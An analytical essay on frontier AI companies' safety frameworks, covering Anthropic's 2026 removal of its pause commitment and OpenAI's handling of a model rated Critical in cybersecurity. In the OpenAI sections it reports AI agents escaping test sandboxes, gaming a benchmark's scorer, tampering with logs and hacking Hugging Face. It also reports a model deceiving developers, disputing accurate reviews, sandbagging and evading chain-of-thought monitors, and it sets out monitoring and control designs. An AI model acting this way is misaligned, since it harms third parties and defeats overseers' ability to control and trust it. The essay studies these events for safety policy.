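Meta also had a framework by 2025, but its Llama 4 models were available for download. Filters on Meta's own products don't protect downloaded copies, so the models themselves need safeguards. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues say this appears harder to undo than making a finished model "unlearn" the material. But if a capability trigger depends on testing a finished model, it comes too late for the developer to clean that model's training data.

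Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed more than ten biological or chemical tests for Claude Opus 4 but found none reported for DeepSeek's R1 as of July 2025. Without such tests, outsiders can't say when a DeepSeek model first came near anyone's threshold. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, by the summer of 2026 anyone could have downloaded a model roughly as capable as ChatGPT agent.

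### The dates side by side

In the table, "not public" means the developer had not reported the information. "Not established" means the answer is unknown, and the company may well have had a safeguard or published a date for it.

| Developer | Relevant commitment | First model near the threshold | Safeguard in use | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for comparison | 19 September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Filters on requests and answers |
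| OpenAI | In force by February 2025, revised by April 2025 | Deep research, "on the cusp", February 2025; ChatGPT agent, treated as High, 17 July 2025 | First blocking monitor 16 April 2025; full set 17 July 2025 | Refusal training, two-stage monitor, account bans |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | By 1 August 2025 | Blocking of answers, later review of usage, account bans |
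| xAI | By 20 August 2025 | Not established | Refusal policy by 19 September 2025; separate filter not established | Refusal policy |
| Meta | By the end of 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Not public; no biology tests reported for R1 by July 2025 | Not established | Not established |

By their own classifications, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had an exposed period of zero, since the safeguards were running when the models that needed them came out. Their deployment lags are harder to calculate, because neither company has said when its filters first worked well enough to use.

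### Triggers, imitation or shared evidence

Each company may have done what its own framework required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may instead have followed Anthropic to avoid looking careless by comparison. It is also possible that all three learned at about the same time that the risk had grown, and would have acted without any framework.

The dates count most clearly against imitation, at least for OpenAI. Its first blocking monitor came 36 days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, so it cannot have been a response to that launch. By July 2025 OpenAI had also been working on biological and chemical risks for more than a year, so that work began before Anthropic published its plan for filters in October 2024. But OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's research in early 2025, and Anthropic's launch may have made it easier to call a model High in public. Google DeepMind acted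 71 days after Anthropic and 15 days after OpenAI, which fits equally well with copying them or following its own rule.

The evidence that the triggers prompted these safeguards is that both companies made their promises first, and that internal bodies reviewed the safeguards before each launch. But OpenAI installed its first monitor before its trigger was met, and Google kept its safeguards after deciding that its trigger had not been met. Acting early is consistent with if-then commitments, because companies are supposed to prepare before they reach a threshold, and OpenAI said in February that it was preparing to cross its own. However, a company that was merely worried about biological weapons would also have prepared early, which makes it hard to test whether the triggers made the difference.

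Shared evidence explains the timing best. The three companies released models of broadly similar ability within a few months of one another and used some of the same tests, including virology questions from SecureBio and laboratory questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Their warnings were therefore not fully independent, because a flaw in the shared tests could have misled all three. Scores alone did not determine the timing, since even GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had beaten the average human score of 40% on SecureBio's virology questions, and OpenAI did not treat it as High.

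Triggers and evidence are also hard to separate because the frameworks commit companies to testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warning signs to act on partly because they had agreed to look for them. DeepSeek reported no such tests, so it may never have had the evidence that worried the others. My best guess is that the models' growing abilities determined when the companies acted, and that the frameworks helped ensure they finished the safeguards before launch rather than some months later.

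The comparison with DeepSeek can't confirm this. DeepSeek is a single company, and it gives away its weights, which alone could explain a missing filter. Differences in laws and voluntary commitments also complicate any such comparison.

Because some companies disclose much less than others, a blank in the table may mean that a developer added a safeguard late or only that it documented the safeguard poorly. Even the companies that publish a lot have often published late. OpenAI released the card for deep research weeks after the product, and Fortune (2025) reported that April that Google had not yet published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the model was already out. Critics found Google's eventual card too thin, and Fortune reported similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4.

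Better records from xAI and Meta would help more than better records from DeepSeek, because xAI and Meta both had frameworks. If either released a model near the threshold without adequate protection, having a framework was not enough. If both had strong safeguards ready in time, the case for triggers would be somewhat stronger, though they too could have been reacting to competitors or to the same test results.

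## Anthropic's harder commitments and their removal in 2026

Anthropic had its filters against biological misuse running when it released the model that needed them, but its Responsible Scaling Policy also contained promises that were much harder to keep. It promised to protect its model weights from thieves, eventually including governments, and to stop training or releasing models if its protections weren't ready. It narrowed the security promise in May 2025 and dropped the promise to stop in February 2026. In its own judgement, none of its models had by then reached the levels at which keeping the promise to stop would have become very expensive.

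### What Anthropic had promised

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment covered training as well as release because a trained model could be stolen.

A model at ASL-3 therefore had to meet a security standard as well as have the filters. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned, many of which it already had. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, and researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. Company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also plant fake weights in its network, so that anyone who accessed them would reveal a break-in.

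Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined and hoped to define them as it learned more. In March 2025 it specified which capabilities would require more than ASL-3. The table lists these thresholds and the requirements as people generally understood them, according to Karnofsky.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Weights safe from state-backed attackers, and perhaps filters that such attackers could not beat |
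| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | Weights safe from state-backed attackers, and perhaps filters that such attackers could not beat |

### Weight security and the amendment of May 2025

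To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits work because the weights of a large model are very large files. For example, a thief copying one terabyte at a capped rate of 10 megabits per second would need more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice.

Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic build up its security staff and systems more aggressively, which he thinks was good. He is less sure about the emphasis on weights. A company also has to fix many small weaknesses that aren't specific to weights, and he worries that Anthropic neglected this duller work because the policy drew attention elsewhere.

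Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier version without the limits on outgoing data.

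On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic settled the question by amending a footnote. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in its public log.

Anthropic met its security promise on time under the amended standard, since the required protection against theft was in place when Claude Opus 4 came out, but not under the stricter earlier text. The amendment may have been a sensible correction of an impossible demand, but Anthropic made it a week before the deadline and so gets little credit for meeting the new standard. It had also relaxed the standard for its filters before activating ASL-3, so both halves of ASL-3 were easier to meet in 2025 than the earlier policies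 would have led one to expect.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said that the old approach had worked for ASL-3 but would probably fail at higher levels, partly because nobody could tell when a model had reached them.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

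Anthropic had similar trouble with the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

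When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it acted as if the model had, which was feasible because the filters were affordable. If the required response is to stop training for a year or more, treating every doubtful case as a crossing becomes extremely expensive. A buffer below a threshold therefore works much better for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones.

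The company had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. But the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case, and policymakers had turned towards economic growth and international competition. Anthropic found little progress on safety at the US federal level.

It also doubted that one company could meet the later requirements at all. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND considers SL5 impossible at present and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the later thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from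 states by then, except by pausing, which might last years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic could have defined the undefined levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and removed the obligation instead.

### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky led the rewriting and had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Another of his reasons for the change was the enormous pressure he felt to conclude that the models lacked the abilities covered by the policy, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. If staff had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, which could have damaged it severely. He doesn't think the company made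 unreasonable calls as a result.

If this is right, making the consequence of a trigger more severe can make the trigger less likely to go off. The tests leave room for judgement, and the people judging know that one answer will stop the company's main work. Even without lying, they might ask for one more study or give more weight to the test on which the model did badly.

The evidence for this pressure is one man's account, which he used to defend a change he wanted. But a company doesn't usually benefit when a senior employee admits that its safety judgements were under pressure. His account also fits the incentives, which at least some people probably felt.

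More generally, he argues that forcing functions, public targets that make an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off, work best when the target is ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying to beat his own best time than if he were trying to set a world record. Resistance to jailbreaks was hard but possible, and many departments worked towards it. The ASL-4 requirements were so daunting and vague that the urgency disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the threshold was still far off.

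The original targets came from asking what would make the risk low, with little regard for what a company could do. Karnofsky assumed in 2023 that companies would object to impossible targets. He now adds that a target should remain worth reaching if circumstances change.

This is persuasive as advice on how to get a safeguard built quickly, but the level of danger does not depend on what a company finds achievable. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if every achievable measure still left the risk too high. A policy made only of achievable targets includes no response to that situation.

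### The roadmap and the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. But it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else.

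Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends much more than Anthropic itself plans to do. It recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research have security roughly at RAND's SL4, the second-highest level, and be able to argue that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold is mainly to finish several security and monitoring projects and publish the results.

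Those projects appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will report openly on its progress and try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. The table shows the main goals and their status on 19 October 2026, as Anthropic reported it.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
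| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| List what isolated, highly secure networks would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to specific weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
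| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution, a document on how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development centrally and have AI check the records | 1 January 2027 | Open |
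| Make a long list of general security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Several of the goals that Anthropic met on time only required it to write or start something. The jailbreak goal was harder because it was a research problem, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounty hunters 24 times, using eight questions on each of three generations of its biology filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and equalled it in one. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but outsiders can at least see what it measured.

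The output-tracing project, which is meant to reveal whether someone has secretly altered a model, also went beyond a prototype. It went from a plan to company-wide use in about six months, and Anthropic now adds signatures to all its internal model traffic. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault. No comparison shows how long the work would have taken without a published date.

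The changes are harder to assess. Anthropic postponed the work on isolated networks by four and a half months so the same people could speed up its general security improvements. The policy permits this kind of reprioritising, and Karnofsky had complained that the general work was being neglected. Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its deadline, having tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. This may well be reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic no longer needed a goal or failed to reach it.

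The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some internal models as well as public ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument on separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have harmful goals. It also discusses how the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Under the policy, Anthropic must admit when it thinks a risk is high in absolute terms, even if it decides to go ahead.

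Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

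### The research threshold in November 2026

The current policy has a single threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would otherwise see, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause.

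The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective:

one year of ordinary progress = 3 × 3 = 9-fold

two years of ordinary progress = 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Progress counts as doubled if the 81-fold gain comes in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double the results.

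On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

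This was less than nine months after the company removed the pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5 as the doubling of progress. Under the old policy, a model with that ability would have had to wait for protection against state-backed attackers. The November decision might not have triggered the old rule, because AI R&D-5 concerned what a model could do and Anthropic was relying on a forecast. Still, the company would probably soon have had to pause, use its escape clause or defend a finding that no model had reached AI R&D-5.

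The new policy requires much less. Anthropic's plan for the threshold includes the central records of AI development, which were still unfinished in October and due on 1 January 2027. The policy also requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report omits important information. Anthropic has declared that its rate of progress meets the threshold but has not named a model that does, so it is unclear whether the review requirement applies yet.

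METR, an outside reviewer, had already examined part of the August report, using a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These events partly support Karnofsky's account of the pressure. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant stopping, Anthropic was willing to declare it crossed based on a forecast. But if METR's suspicion is correct, the company was slow to recognise an earlier warning even when doing so would have had few consequences for it. The November statement also appeared in a securities filing, and companies can be sued for omitting important risks from such filings. This legal risk may explain the candour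 just as well as the new policy does.

### The dispute over revisable promises

Critics' first objection is that a promise isn't binding if the company can change it when it becomes hard to keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about which models Anthropic will release. The company promises to make a good argument for its decisions, but it also judges whether the argument is good.

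The timing makes this objection stronger. Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after saying that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. The removal also ended the duty to write a case for each model that crossed the threshold, although the sabotage reports and Risk Reports cover some of the same ground. Anthropic had done something similar on a smaller scale in 2024, when it finished a set of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

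People had also relied on the promise. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. Other companies modelled their frameworks on the policy, and lawmakers drew on those frameworks. Employees may have relied on the promise too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, though he doesn't say how many had the promise to pause in mind. But if a company gains staff and goodwill from a promise, it owes something to the people who joined or trusted it as a result, even if the policy's terms allowed it to change its mind.

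The loss may also have practical effects. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that breaking the promise by releasing a dangerous model would have drawn public scrutiny. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will get less attention than a broken promise would have. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have offered more in exchange, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before each very capable release.

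A related argument is that companies should honour the triggers they would have written years ago, whether or not they published them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. A cautious developer asked in 2023 which events should halt training might well have listed this. By 2026 people had reached it in small steps, each only a little more alarming than the last, and much more money depended on continuing. Neither the gradual escalation nor the money would have influenced the developer in 2023. If-then commitments are made in advance to avoid such influences, so it would be odd to ignore the earlier judgement just when they are strongest.

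The obvious weakness of this argument is that people knew less in 2023. They expected tests to produce clearer results than they did, and a rule based on that mistake could halt useful work for no benefit. The argument is easier to defend if the old trigger is a default, which a company may depart from only if it names something it has learned since. That the trigger has become expensive to follow would not count.

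Only some of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 meet this standard. The company did discover that the tests were ambiguous, but the difficulty of keeping out states was already known. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that such security would be out of reach if powerful AI came soon. He also says that the lack of regulation was not new by 2026. Those two problems may still justify the change, but the company could have admitted them when it made the promise.

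Defenders reply that the promise was never absolute, and the policy had always allowed Anthropic to loosen its requirements in some circumstances. But as Williams and Freund describe it, the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Readers of the first version therefore had good reason to think the commitment was firm. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

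A better reply is that revising the policy took Karnofsky about a year, and the board has to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A promise that takes a year to undo can still influence a company in the meantime, as the filters suggest, but it offers much less protection against a danger the company can see coming two years ahead.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have helped. He expects that if Anthropic paused while the evidence was ambiguous, it would look alarmist and its competitors would gain ground. He thinks it was better to change the policy openly than to abandon it at the last moment. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. If Anthropic was never going to pause, they prefer that it say so and publish more about its risks. They also note that it kept all its existing safeguards.

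Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better models.

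The company had also held back finished models. Eadicicco (2026) reported a pause in general releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Johnson quotes Amodei explaining that the misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models.

These delays give both sides evidence. They show that Anthropic can slow down without a rule that forces it to, as Karnofsky had said it might. But they also show that it can withstand a short unilateral pause, which weakens the case for deleting every unconditional promise to pause. A promise to pause for no more than a few weeks or months might have been ambitious and achievable in the sense Karnofsky recommends. Anthropic alone now decides how long to wait. According to Johnson, Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he gave no standard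 that the weights must meet before training begins.

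## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, OpenAI still had a rule that could stop work on a model. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model that reaches its Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It released Astra 27 days later with stronger safeguards. But OpenAI was already tightening its controls, because about a month before the finding other OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

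### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

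In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them;
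- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The levels also differ in when the safeguards must be in place:

| Protection | High in cybersecurity | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | During development | During development, to a stricter standard |
| Safeguards against malicious users | Before release | During development |
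| Safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself | Before large-scale use inside OpenAI | During development |

OpenAI had not written the stricter standard. Until it did, the framework required it to "halt further development" of any Critical model. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The first version, from December 2023, already limited development as well as deployment, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

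The chief executive or a designee decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and does not have to wait for the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could develop attacks on software. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. They bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

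Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

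OpenAI already had monitors that could have read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not on every test or training run in which a model could use tools. No monitor was running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

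### From the finding to the release

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Fairly quickly, it restored code execution in a safer form, then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release.

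Later, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), adding that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
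| 7–13 July | OpenAI's agents use the message board and break into Hugging Face |
| After the break-in | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI formally rates Astra Critical |
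| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The time from trigger to release was:

24 days left in August + 3 days in September = 27 days

This is close to the 29 days between OpenAI's warning about biology in June 2025 and its first High launch in that field. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not need it for the September release. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

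OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the formal rating, which came 25 days after the first announcement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer itself, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system. The benchmark scores are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access (meant for people who defend computer systems), not for the standard product.

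The release came only two days after the formal rating. OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient when it announced the rating, so its earlier suspicion, rather than the rating, had prompted the preparations. If the company had waited for certainty before acting, it would have had almost no time to prepare or would have had to launch much later. A buffer avoids this problem, and OpenAI applied one here even though its rule for Critical models did not precisely define one.

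By OpenAI's own judgement, the public had no exposed period, because the new safeguards came with the product. There probably was one inside the company, because OpenAI had been training and testing Astra before 7 August, when it first required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI also paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. On 18 August a significant number of the paused activities were still on hold. On a strict reading, the framework required all work to stop until OpenAI had written its Critical standard. The company could answer that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, and that the requirements it then drew up were the missing standard. That answer fits the wording, but it means OpenAI set the standard while a finished or nearly finished product was waiting for it. Anthropic, which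 also left its highest levels undefined, removed the obligation when it could not see how to meet them. OpenAI kept the obligation and decided within four weeks that it had complied.

### What OpenAI adopted, and what it cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes most of the changes inside the company. The first group concerns isolation. Research programs that execute model-written code must now run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that an agent that defeats one of them cannot reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that agents might attack and reduced accounts' standing permissions.

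Monitoring now has several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. The whole process could therefore take an hour, which is slow compared with the speed of a computer program, but the agents in July had been active for days.

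OpenAI says the computing overhead of its monitoring, roughly 20%, varies a lot by type of work. At that rate, if a set of training runs needs 1,000 chips to generate the model's output, monitoring takes roughly another 200. Anthropic's first filters had a similar overhead, which the company later cut sharply, so OpenAI's may fall too. OpenAI says the stricter security also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

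The release safeguards were mostly stronger versions of existing ones. OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks better and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. It initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more people who defend computer systems. It also added the kind of monitoring it used internally to the product, where a monitor can stop a task that seems unauthorised. OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

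Two events a few weeks apart led to these measures, and the best clue to what prompted each measure is the set of models it covers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, so a new rule that also applies to Sol cannot result from the Critical threshold alone.

| Measure | What it covers | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The latest models meant for release | Break-in |
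| Stronger isolation for research | Runs that execute untrusted code | Break-in |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools | Sol and anything more capable | Break-in |
| Monitoring of all other use with tools | Astra | Finding of 7 August |
| Pause on work below the strictest security level | Astra | Finding of 7 August |
| Stronger protection and encryption of weights | Astra and similar models | Finding of 7 August |
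| Delayed release, limited access to cyber abilities | Astra | Finding of 7 August |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Future versions of Astra | Both |

Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the training pause to the break-in and further security restrictions to the evidence about Astra.

### Test results before and after

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on several tests. Some of the figures come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release.

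| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyberattack requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Comparison level | About half as many |

In the first test, the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI modelled the second test on the break-in, placing tempting targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model that could not solve a task would attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI ran Sol without the safeguards that protect customers. In a further test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the decision.

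The results are encouraging, but they compare two models, so they cannot show what the August measures achieved. OpenAI says Astra's better behaviour came from several long-running projects, some of which changed the data used in the first stage of training. Work on that stage must have begun before 7 August, so OpenAI probably made much of the improvement before it knew that Astra might be Critical.

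Outside tests were less favourable. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report that the UK AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's result of zero may therefore show mainly that Astra does not misbehave when given the particular opportunity in OpenAI's test.

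Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests with such instructions, and it found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary text. Still, the chain of thought was becoming less informative as OpenAI expanded its monitoring of it.

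### Why the framework had not required the monitoring

OpenAI says its later tests indicate that the safeguards on its products in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, this was a clear case of deployment lag, because OpenAI already had working safeguards on its products but did not use them in the test in which the agents escaped.

The framework's rules help explain the gap. Most of its requirements for High models took effect at release. In cybersecurity, it also required safeguards against harmful actions by the model before "large-scale internal deployment", but it did not say whether a test counts as deployment. A test with 1,200 agents is large, but engineers could easily think of it as research rather than deployment.

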